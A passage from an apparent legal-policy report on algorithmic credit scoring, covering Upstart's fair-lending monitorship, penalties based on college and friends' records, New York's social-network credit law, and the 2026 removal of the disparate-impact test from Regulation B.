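In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis uses simulated loan pricing based on real mortgage data to argue that regulators should test how a pricing rule affects a population of borrowers, instead of banning suspect inputs and not measuring outcomes. After a ban, a flexible model can recover a protected characteristic from the remaining inputs, as with the 25 shopping facts in the last section. Banning every input that correlates with race would leave little to predict with, and the loss of accuracy can itself hurt people whom lenders have historically excluded. Gillis also shows that a model with access to the protected characteristic can sometimes produce smaller gaps between groups than one without it.

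Once an audit finds a gap, the next step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, another model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap. Many models can predict repayment almost equally well while making mistakes on different people, so a developer can train many and compare their accuracy and gaps.

The table shows how outcomes for the 200 applicants change as the lender shifts weight from their friends' records to their own. The errors come from the formal credit model described earlier.

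| Weight on own record | Average squared error | Score, first group | Score, second group | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The ratio rises from 0 to 1 with a tiny loss of accuracy, because everyone now reaches the cutoff of 0.3. The second group still scores 0.30 lower and would probably pay more for its loans. Whether the lender should go further, to 0.7, depends on how much accuracy it would lose to narrow the gap.

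Kariotakis and Konar's repair, described earlier, shrank gaps with little loss of accuracy, but a lender that used it to score applicants differently by race would risk committing disparate treatment. Relman Colfax's search on Upstart's model used race only to compare finished models. An optimiser tried many combinations of the existing inputs, retrained the model on each one, and recorded each version's accuracy and gaps.

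Some alternatives help one group at the expense of another. Relman Colfax rejected any that pushed another group's ratio below its warning line of 0.90, significantly widened an existing large gap, or predicted risk much less accurately for one group. In its example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. Without the warning line, that slight harm to women could rule out the alternative.

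### One applicant, several colleges

Banks use Upstart's model, which has more than 1,500 inputs, to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, told Upstart that it had no present intention of taking action over the model under fair lending law. In 2019 the bureau published Upstart's own comparison with a traditional model. Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants at interest rates 16 per cent lower, and approvals rose by between 23 and 29 per cent for every race, ethnicity and sex tested. But an equal percentage rise leaves the ratio between two groups' approval rates unchanged. If approval rates of 45 and 60 per cent both rise by 27 per cent, they become 57 and 76 per cent, and their ratio is still 0.75.

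In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, tested the model from outside. Its report, *Educational Redlining* (2020), describes how staff invented borrowers and requested rates through the lenders' public websites. The Upstart borrower was a 24-year-old New Yorker with a bachelor's degree who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt over five years. Staff changed only the college and kept income, savings and job the same. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University, and a graduate of New Mexico State University would pay $1,724 more.

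This was in effect a neighbour-swap test on a group-average variable, because the testers kept the borrower the same and changed the classmates. The group's director, Seth Frotman, said that borrowers were paying a penalty for "who they sit next to in the classroom". A similar comparison at Wells Fargo found that a community college student would pay $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan. This is weaker evidence of such a penalty because the bank sold two separate loans, with repayment terms of 12 and 15 years, and the testers compared the average of each loan's advertised rates.

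Upstart objected that the testers had made 26 requests over two and a half months using one real person's credit report. It said that both the report and the model had changed in that time, and that these changes explained about half of the price differences. It added that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. The Student Borrower Protection Center replied that no relevant change had occurred in the period its findings covered. Relman Colfax took no side. Even if Upstart is right, about $1,750 of the Howard penalty remains, and a mid-range rate among the 26 does not show that graduates of Howard and New York University were offered the same price.

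Answers to a Senate inquiry then showed that Upstart sorted about 2,700 schools into eight tiers, mainly by the average admission test scores of their incoming students, and gave the model the tier of each applicant's school. More than 95 per cent of historically Black colleges were in the bottom half. Hiller and Jones (2022), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, imagine students learning that their own admission test results will decide their credit. Upstart's method was stranger, because it marked down a student with excellent results for the low average of their college.

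In response to the Senate inquiry and the advocates, the company stopped using test scores and began grouping colleges by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted for colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one minority group. If graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000, a minority college at $44,000 is treated like another college at $55,000, because both are 10 per cent above their group's average. Howard, whose students are 89 per cent Black, qualifies for this adjustment. New Mexico State, the other college in the test, does not, because only about 59 per cent of its students are Latino, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020).

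### What the monitor found

In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax was to check whether Upstart's model harmed any protected group and whether a less discriminatory alternative could predict just as well (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The parties planned for the monitoring to last two years, but the final report came out in March 2024.

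Using applications from early 2021, the monitor found an approval ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants. Women were also approved less often than men, but their ratio was above 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were approved more often than their comparison groups. Black, Hispanic and female borrowers paid somewhat higher rates, though no standardised difference reached 0.30. The approval gap for Black applicants remained a year later. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information. A joint announcement, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024), says that the monitor found no pricing disparities, but the monitor had found some and judged them too small to pursue.

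Upstart called the racial gap in approvals an industry-wide problem rooted in decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The monitor also checked each input and found no sign that any of them was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. This fits Gillis's argument, since the gap in approvals existed even though every input passed. But the method could not examine combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, and the monitor said it could not rule out proxies. The National Consumer Law Center's *Examples of Discrimination* (2025) overstates the finding by saying that the model used no proxies.

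Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes two serious candidates from the search for alternatives. The monitor compared both with the model in use and measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where lower is better.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | improves | improves more; every group reaches 0.90 |
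| Applicants who accept a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the banks and investors who fund the loans | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit figures assume that the existing model's predictions are exact. In the monitor's tests, that model and both alternatives overpredicted defaults, so the real cost could be lower. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers but missed more of those who defaulted.

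Upstart had updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended the method of searching instead of Model 2 itself.

### How much accuracy to give up

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations but not its test of whether an alternative model is accurate enough. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) calls this the critical issue.

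An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose the present model's error is 980, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,020 on five test sets, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The present model's average error is 1,000, with a margin of uncertainty (one standard error) of about 7 points. The monitor would accept the alternative, because its average error of 1,005 is within the range that Upstart had accepted when it adopted its present model. Upstart, which compares the two models on each test set, would reject the alternative because it is worse on all five.

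Upstart's comparison is the better test of whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference matters to a business. With enough data, it would detect even a negligible loss. The monitor's range is also affected by the amount of data. It narrows as the lender tests on more, so how much accuracy a lender should give up depends partly on how much testing it has done. In the real case, the range was 10 points with five test sets and about 5 with fifteen, and Model 2 only just fell within the narrower range.

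The monitor supported its view with a test on later loans. An alternative model trained on loans made before December 2018 was 8.9 points worse than a comparable baseline on other loans from the same period. On loans from early 2019 it was only 0.4 points worse, and it did better on two of the five parts of the data. But the monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using data up to 2021, which gave the alternative some benefit of hindsight.

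Upstart argued that its investors are unusually sensitive to accuracy. The monitor answered that a lender that accepts no measurable loss of accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, which could make the search "window-dressing". Upstart's own practice suggests a compromise, which is to accept losses of less than 1 point, since Upstart normally doesn't replace its model for a gain that small. That standard would still have ruled out Model 2.

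Upstart said its own search method, which trains a second model to detect gaps and push the first to reduce them, could narrow the gaps substantially. The monitor did not verify this, and it objected that Upstart planned to use the new method mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80 and to keep an older one for most cases between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart also proposed lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, but the two organisations and the monitor declined to take part.

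Researchers also disagree about this question in general terms. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue that a purely numerical definition is not enough. Someone who already knows which past borrowers repaid can choose which mistakes a rule makes, so that it matches the lender's accuracy on those loans with a smaller gap between groups, but the rule may be useless for new applicants. Comparing models on data not used to build them helps, but they conclude that the final judgement has to rest on what is reasonable. They also find mathematical and computational limits on what a search for alternatives can achieve, though not severe ones. American law has recently changed on the separate question of whether a lender has a legal duty to adopt an alternative.

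### A penalty that falls evenly

The monitorship did not examine how a borrower's college affects the cost of their loan, which was the question that prompted it. Relman Colfax tested the model only after Upstart had changed how it treated colleges, and did not try to measure the effect of the change. Nobody published a repeat of the 2020 test with full access to the model.

The new treatment could close the average gap between minority colleges and others while still penalizing some applicants for their classmates' earnings. A historically Black college whose graduates earn less than the average for such colleges still ranks below one whose graduates earn more. Two Black applicants with identical finances can therefore get different offers because of what other graduates of their colleges earn, and a comparison of Black and white applicants would not show this.

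The lender that refuses anyone whose brother or sister has defaulted is the extreme case. Its adverse impact ratio is exactly 1, so an auditor would have no reason to look for an alternative to this rule.

The search itself can introduce such a penalty. The lender that requires three years of credit history approves 70 per cent of Black applicants and 85 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.82. That is below 0.90, so an auditor would ask the lender to try other rules. Suppose the rule about siblings predicts repayment equally well and approves both groups at the same rate. The search would choose it over the old rule, and Nora would lose her loan because of her brother.

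## United States rules that mention associates directly

Nora's lender treats every racial group alike, so she needs a law that deals directly with associates. The main federal rule of this kind for lending is a paragraph in the official commentary to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

Besides the seven personal traits named earlier, the act protects applicants who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains the commentary, and its *Comment for 1002.2* also includes among the prohibited grounds the characteristics of people "with whom the applicant associates". A lender may not refuse someone because of their dealings with members of a certain religion, the national origin of the tenants in a building it is financing, or the race of the neighbours around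 a house offered as collateral.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the effects test and rewrites the comments on credit scoring, discouraging applicants, evaluating applications and special lending programmes, but leaves the comment on associates unchanged. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

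### A friend's religion and a friend's default

Suppose Leah belongs to no church, but five of her six closest friends belong to the same church. A lender that refuses her a loan because of their membership discriminates because of religion, even though the religion is not hers. Showing that members of that church default more often would not be a defence.

Nora's lender objects to her brother's default and would object equally whatever his race or religion. Default is not on the list, so the comment does not help her.

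An auditor could tell the two cases apart with two neighbour swaps. The first replaces the applicant's friends with people who have the same repayment records but a different religion, and the second with people of the same religion but different records. If the first swap changes the score, the lender's model conflicts with the comment. If only the second does, the model penalises people for their associates' repayment records, which the comment allows.

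The first swap can miss a model that relies on a stand-in for religion, such as links to a church's Facebook page. Under the 2026 commentary, such a neutral criterion is illegal only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy to intentionally favour or disadvantage a group. A lender would break the rule if it chose friends' default rates to keep out members of Leah's friends' church, but probably not if its model found the pattern during training without anyone intending it.

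The commentary also bars credit scoring systems from using any prohibited ground except age as a variable. Since those grounds include the traits of associates, a developer should not give a graph neural network each person's race or marital status and let message passing carry it into predictions about their friends. It is less clear whether the commentary covers a lender that marks someone down because their friends receive public assistance, such as food stamps, since the paragraph on associates names only the seven personal traits.

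### New York's ban on friends' credit records

New York has a law aimed at social scoring. Newsday traced it to a 2015 interview with Will Lansing, chief executive of the credit scoring company FICO, who said that the number of times people use the word "wasted" in their Facebook profiles has some value in predicting repayment. Legislators introduced the first bill in 2016, and FICO later said it had never proposed using such data. One state senator and three Assembly members voted against the final version. The governor signed it on 25 November 2019, and it took effect immediately. The law would not have prohibited what Lansing described, because those words are the applicant's own.

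The law applies to consumer reporting agencies and licensed lenders. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines a consumer reporting agency as anyone who regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply reports to third parties, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative. Lenddo would probably have fitted this description if it had sold its scores to New York banks. Under *N.Y. Banking Law Section 340* (Public.Law), a lender needs a licence to make personal loans of up to $25,000, or business loans of up to $50,000, at higher interest rates than unlicensed lenders may charge.

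Banks do not normally need the licence, and a bank that scores its own applicants does not supply reports to anyone else. The law would therefore probably not apply if American Express repeated its 2008 limit cuts, because the company used its own customers' repayments.

Neither an agency nor a licensed lender may "collect, evaluate, report or maintain in the file" any of the following:

- the creditworthiness, credit standing or credit capacity of members of the consumer's social network, for the purpose of judging the consumer's creditworthiness;
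- the average of those things across the network;
- any group score that is not the consumer's own creditworthiness, standing or capacity.

The first item needs its limit on purpose because a credit bureau already keeps files on most of those friends as consumers themselves.

The words "in the file" may leave a gap, because New York defines a consumer's file as the information an agency has recorded and retained. An agency could use a network model to compute a score from friends' records and store only the score. It would say that nothing about the friends entered the file. A regulator could answer that the agency had still collected and evaluated their records, and the regulator's reading fits the purpose of the law better.

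A larger limit is the law's definition of a social network as a group of people whom the consumer has authorised to be part of their "social media communications and network". An accepted Facebook friend qualifies, but Nora's brother qualifies only if the two are connected online. Newsday reported that the law covers Twitter followers, but anyone can follow a public account without its owner's approval, so the wording may not include them. The table shows how the law applies to the main kinds of score.

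| What the score uses | Ban on friends' records and their average | Ban on group scores |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings of accepted Facebook friends | Applies | Probably applies to an average |
| Ratings of friends of friends | Applies only if the applicant has also accepted them | Arguable |
| Repayment records of people the applicant phones | Applies only to those who are also social media contacts | Arguable if the lender combines them into one number |
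| Default rate of the applicant's college | Does not apply | Arguable |
| A graph neural network with social media links and friends' credit records | Applies, subject to the dispute over "in the file" | Arguable |
| The number of friends | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The group-score ban does not define "group" or mention social networks. Read literally, it prohibits an agency from keeping a college's default rate in a graduate's file. Limiting the ban to friends would also make it nearly redundant, since the law already bans the average of friends' records. However, the next sentence requires officials to record complaints about "group credit ratings of their social media network", and the official summary of the bill mentions only the credit scores of people in an individual's social network. A court could well conclude that legislators had only friends in mind.

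Even on the literal reading, the rule might not cover some group-average variables. For example, Upstart once built tiers from admission test scores, which did not measure anybody's credit, whereas a college's default rate measures how a group repays.

The subdivision on social networks still has its 2019 wording in the New York State Senate's *Prohibited information* (2026), which was last revised in June 2026 and now also bans reporting medical debt. The parallel ban for lenders, in the New York State Senate's *Acts required of licensees; acts prohibited* (2019), also requires lenders that file scoring formulas with the state to certify that the formulas leave out internet viewing history, but they do not have to certify anything about friends.

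The state's superintendent of financial services and the director of its consumer protection division enforce the law, and both must use their hotlines to document complaints. An unnamed official told Newsday in 2019 that the state had received none that year. No enforcement action or court ruling under the law appears to be public. Nobody may be breaking it, as online lenders had dropped their plans for social scoring by 2016, but consumers may also be unable to tell when friends' records have counted against them. Consumers may also be able to sue, because the state's credit reporting statute imposes civil liability for wilful and negligent violations.

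A credit bureau facing such a case could argue that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act overrides New York's law, because the Act blocks some state rules about what credit reports may contain. In 2022 the CFPB interpreted the Act's effect on state rules narrowly, but it withdrew that interpretation in May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In October 2025 it issued a new one, under which the Act blocks a much wider range of state rules. Courts do not have to follow the new interpretation, and the argument is weaker against the ban that applies to licensed lenders, because that ban governs lending rather than credit reports.

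### Reasons for a refusal

An adverse action notice is the document most likely to reveal that a lender used friends' records. Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The lender must give its main reasons, and they must match what it actually considered. A lender that refused an applicant because of her brother's default would therefore have to say so when giving its reasons, and "insufficient credit history" would be false.

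The duty also covers existing customers whose terms get worse, as Kevin Johnson's did when American Express cut his credit limit.

To pick the main reasons for a refusal, lenders with scoring models can use a method in the commentary that compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. The lender then reports the factors where the applicant fell furthest below average. In the earlier example of 200 applicants, everyone earns 0.40 from their own record. Friends' records add 0.12 in the first group and subtract 0.24 in the second, an average of −0.06. A refused applicant from the second group matches the average on her own record but is 0.18 below it on friends' records, so the notice must give friends' records as a reason.

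The same method can also hide the effect of friends' records. Suppose another applicant has a record of 0.4 and three friends with records of 0.2. She gets 0.16 from her own record and 0.12 from her friends', for a total of 0.28, just below the cutoff of 0.30. Her own record is well below average and her friends' records are above average, so the notice would give her own payments as the reason. But if the lender had no data on her friends, the model would give her own record its full weight, and she would score 0.40 and get the loan.

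Long lists of inputs create a similar problem. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Suppose a woman loses 40, 30, 25 and 20 points for facts about herself and 15 for her friends' records, and misses the cutoff by 10. She would have got the loan if the lender had ignored her friends' records, but a notice giving the four largest deductions would not mention those records.

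The biggest gap in these rules is pricing. Under Regulation B, a lender that turns down the terms an applicant asked for and offers others does not have to send an adverse action notice if the applicant accepts the offer. A lender could therefore charge Nora 15 per cent instead of 10 because of her brother without sending her one. If it set the higher rate based on a credit report, it might have to send her a separate notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but that notice would not have to explain the lender's own model.

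Other rights depend on where the lender got the information, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes for rental history. If a consumer report contributed to a refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, and the applicant can then inspect the file and dispute errors. If the lender used its own customers' records, there is no outside company to name. Nora would have trouble correcting a mistake in either case, because the mistake would be in her brother's file.

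The CFPB used to publish guidance on how these duties apply to complex models. A 2022 circular addressed lenders whose algorithms are hard to interpret. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, the CFPB's position was that a lender cannot excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the closest reason on the sample forms. In an example close to Johnson's case, it said that a lender that acted because of where a customer shopped would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

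The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" in its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but it does not appear to have issued a replacement on notices for complex models. Regulation B still requires specific and accurate reasons, and the 2026 revision did not change that requirement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has explained to lawyers how they can still use the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. States can also act, and Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest covered inaccurate notices.

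It has become less certain how much detail a notice needs. "Credit records of people in your social network" would probably satisfy the regulation, because a lender need not explain how or why a factor lowered a score. With that wording, Nora would not know whose record it was. More detail would help her check it, but would also reveal her brother's debts to her.

### Disability, illness in the family and insurance

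The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bars employers from rejecting a qualified applicant because of the known disability of someone with whom the applicant is known to have a relationship. A similar clause covers businesses open to the public, including banks and insurance offices. A bank that lowered a mother's score because her son was disabled would risk violating this clause. A separate provision protects much of the ordinary risk assessment that insurers do under state law.

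The word "known" makes these clauses hard to apply to a learned model. Suppose a hiring score drops because an applicant often pays a clinic that treats her husband. If nobody at the company knows of his illness, she may struggle to prove that the employer rejected her because of it. The Fair Housing Act's clause omits the word "known". It protects buyers and renters from discrimination because of the disability of "any person associated with" them, and could matter for the scores that landlords use to screen tenants.

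All these rules protect people from prejudice against an associate's group. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 comes closer to what Nora needs, because it restricts the use of relatives' records. Its definition of genetic information includes diseases in a person's family, so a health insurer may not charge a woman more because her mother had breast cancer, even if the illness accurately predicts her own risk. An employer may not use the mother's illness in hiring. The act does not cover life insurance or credit.

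State rules on insurers' use of social data mostly address discrimination against protected groups. An official told Newsday that New York had warned insurers about using social media data to set premiums. In a January 2019 letter, the state's financial regulator told life insurers not to use outside data unless they could show that it did not discriminate unlawfully. A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside data, including social media habits, when the result is unfair discrimination by race, sex or other listed traits. An insurer that raised premiums for everyone whose friends had made many claims could comply with the Colorado law if the increase fell evenly across the groups the law protects.

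## United States disparate-impact law since 2025

Few American laws stop a lender from counting a friend's default against an applicant. For decades, the broader check on such scores was a claim of disparate impact, known in credit law as the effects test. Since April 2025, federal agencies have largely abandoned that claim in lending, but it remains available for home loans and under some state laws.

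### The three-step claim

The disparate-impact claim comes from a dispute at a North Carolina power station, where Duke Power required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, against 12 per cent of its Black men. White employees without diplomas who had got those jobs before the requirement were doing them well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the requirements broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that workers could still win against a job-related test by showing that a less harmful test would serve the employer as well.

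Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and re-enacted it in 1976 with more protected traits. A Senate report on the 1976 version named both cases as guides to applying it. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, relied on that history when it adopted the effects test in 1977. For a score that uses friends' records, the claim runs as follows:

1. **Harm to a group.** The applicant shows that a particular practice, counting friends' records, leads the lender to refuse more Black applicants than white ones.
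2. **Business justification.** The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate need, because friends' records help to predict default.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant can still win by showing that the lender could meet the need about as well with less harm.

Suppose that in the earlier example of 200 applicants, the group the lender refuses because of friends' records is Black and the group it approves is white. The lender can justify using friends' records because they make scores more accurate in the formal credit model. But giving slightly more weight to each person's own record gets everyone approved with a tiny loss of accuracy, so the refused applicants should win at the third step.

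The lender's justification for using friends' records depends on how much it already knows about the applicant. If applicants have long payment histories (c = 9 in the credit model), three friends' records reduce the average squared error only from 0.11 to 0.09. A lender could therefore count friends only for people with short histories and keep most of the benefit. That alternative might still leave a racial gap among those people, but the lender would no longer judge someone with twenty years of payments by their friends' records.

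In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas non-profit had argued that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to developments in Black neighbourhoods. The Court required claimants to show that the defendant's own policy causes the disparity. The non-profit lost the following year, when a trial court found that it had not shown this.

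A lender could use this requirement to argue that decades of unequal wages caused the gap in friends' records, and that it merely recorded the result. A neighbour-swap test would rebut part of that argument by showing that the lender's decision to count friends' records turned approvals into refusals. But applicants would need access to the model to run the test, and a court normally orders a lender to provide that access only once a lawsuit looks plausible.

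### The CFPB's reasons and its critics' replies

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal statutes, so this one worked through the agencies that enforce them. In response, the CFPB re-examined Regulation B and in November 2025 proposed to remove the effects test. The proposal received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025), from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, urged the agency to keep the regulation as it was.

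The CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026, and the rule took effect on 21 July. This was the first time the CFPB had taken the position that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The CFPB argues, mainly from the statute's wording, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. The Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the traits it lists. Title VII, by contrast, forbids employers to classify workers in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" their status because of race, and the Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Supreme Court read both of those phrases as referring to the consequences of an action.

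Critics replied that *Griggs* had used "on the basis of" to describe disparate impact three years before Congress chose the same words. They also pointed to the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending, which forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and does not mention effects. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the section allows disparate-impact claims.

This is the hardest objection for the CFPB, because the two lending provisions are so alike. The CFPB answers that other parts of the Fair Housing Act suggest Congress meant to allow disparate-impact claims. A neighbouring section has the phrase about making homes unavailable, and an exemption lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. Appraisers would not need that exemption if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The exemptions in the credit act, by contrast, let lenders ask about or use a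 protected trait, such as age in a statistically sound scoring system, and so protect them from claims of intentional discrimination. This difference means there is less evidence in the credit act that Congress meant to allow disparate-impact claims, but it does not show that Congress rejected them.

Another dispute concerns the rule that punitive damages depend partly on how far a lender's violation was "intentional". Critics say this implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the word may only separate degrees of intent, such as a deliberate breach from a reckless one.

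The critics have a stronger case on the act's history. Congress re-enacted the whole act in 1976, so the Senate report describes a law that contained the ban on discrimination, although supporters of the rule objected that the report came two years after Congress first wrote the ban. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the act to intentional discrimination. The CFPB considers a committee report too weak to supply what the text lacks, and gives little weight to what later Congresses declined to do.

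Appeals courts have seldom looked closely at whether the act allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two have assumed that it does without deciding the question, and two have held that it does, with little discussion of the text. In one of the latter cases, *Miller v. American Express* (1982), the company had penalized a customer for something that happened to an associate. It automatically cancelled a widow's card because her husband, the main cardholder, had died.

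The CFPB also argues that the threat of liability pushes lenders to consider race to even out their results, which may violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Critics answered that the agency had given no example of a lender doing so, and that approving one applicant for credit does not mean refusing another, as it can in university admissions. They added that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would expand credit. Neither side estimated the size of the effect it described, but the difficulty of proving intent applies directly to network models. A graph neural network can learn from friends' records to score one racial group lower without anyone intending it, so the lender's files might contain no evidence of intent.

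A borrower can still sue and argue that the CFPB's rule misreads the act, because courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of statutes after *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). But the act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that adds friends' records to its score while the rule stands could use that defence against borrowers harmed in the meantime.

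### Neutral inputs chosen as proxies

The new commentary still covers a neutral input used deliberately as a proxy. An applicant has to prove that the input works as a proxy and that someone designed or applied it with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. The two-part proxy test described earlier can help prove only the first point.

The difficult case is a lender that adds friends' records because they predict default, discovers in an audit that they mostly hurt Black applicants, and keeps them for their accuracy. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting "because of" a harmful effect, not merely "in spite of" it. A court that applied this standard to credit would probably rule for the lender.

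The lender's position would be weaker if the audit had also shown that friends' records did not improve accuracy, because the lender would then have no obvious reason to keep using them. It would be weaker still if staff had looked for a substitute for postcodes after their lawyers told them to stop using them.

Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical gaps alone cannot prove intentional discrimination. The CFPB declined, reasoning that courts are better placed to judge what evidence is enough. It also declined to state that lenders may go on estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The rule does not ban such checks, but a lender that finds a gap creates a record that it knew about the gap, and it now faces less legal pressure to fix it.

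The word "advantaging" could also affect attempts to reduce the penalty people receive for their associates. Upstart's adjustment for minority colleges, for example, depended on a college's student body, not the applicant's race, but the company adopted it to help graduates of those colleges. A rejected graduate of another college could now argue that the adjustment was a proxy for race designed to advantage others. Dropping the college variable for everybody would avoid that argument.

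### Lawsuits and the Federal Trade Commission

NFHA and three other organisations sued the CFPB over the rule in Washington on 27 May 2026. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, which help lenders test their decisions for discrimination. NFHA (2026) described the rule as reversing 50 years of fair lending protections. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread the act and broke the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to explain their decisions and consider the evidence. One critic of the rule noted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* that the CFPB had admitted it often lacked the data to estimate costs and benefits.

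The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, which could have suspended the rule during the case. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), Judge Beryl Howell scheduled written arguments until 12 January 2027, so lenders will follow the new rule at least until then unless the court acts early. The blog expects the loser to appeal and the case to reach the Supreme Court, where it thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

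The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. Like the first plaintiffs, they also challenge the rule's limits on special lending programmes and its narrower ban on discouraging applicants. The two courts could disagree, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

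Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. In a legal opinion on the credit act, the Department of Justice stressed that disparate impact "is not the default interpretation of antidiscrimination statutes". On 7 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would no longer bring claims of disparate impact or "unfair discrimination", according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC argued that such claims have no natural limit, because "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". But the three-step claim does have a limit, because a lender can defend a gap by showing that its practice meets a real need.

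The FTC will still sue over intentional discrimination in credit, and it will treat its general power over unfair and deceptive practices as a consumer protection law. It could use that power against a company that penalizes people for their associates, even when race is not at issue. The FTC relied on this power in the CompuCredit case, and could likewise accuse a lender of hiding its use of friends' records.

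A claim that the penalty itself is unfair would be harder to prove. The FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The injury is hard to avoid because a borrower cannot make a brother repay his debts, but the lender would point to the lower rates that other borrowers pay. The FTC has not brought such a case over friends' records.

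### What remains for home loans

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision binds lower courts and no agency can overrule it. The act covers loans to buy, build, improve or repair a home, and other loans secured by residential property. It protects people from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin.

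| Effect of counting friends' records | Mortgage | Credit card, car or student loan |
|---|---|---|
| Harms Black applicants, as the lender intended | Illegal under both acts | Illegal under the credit act |
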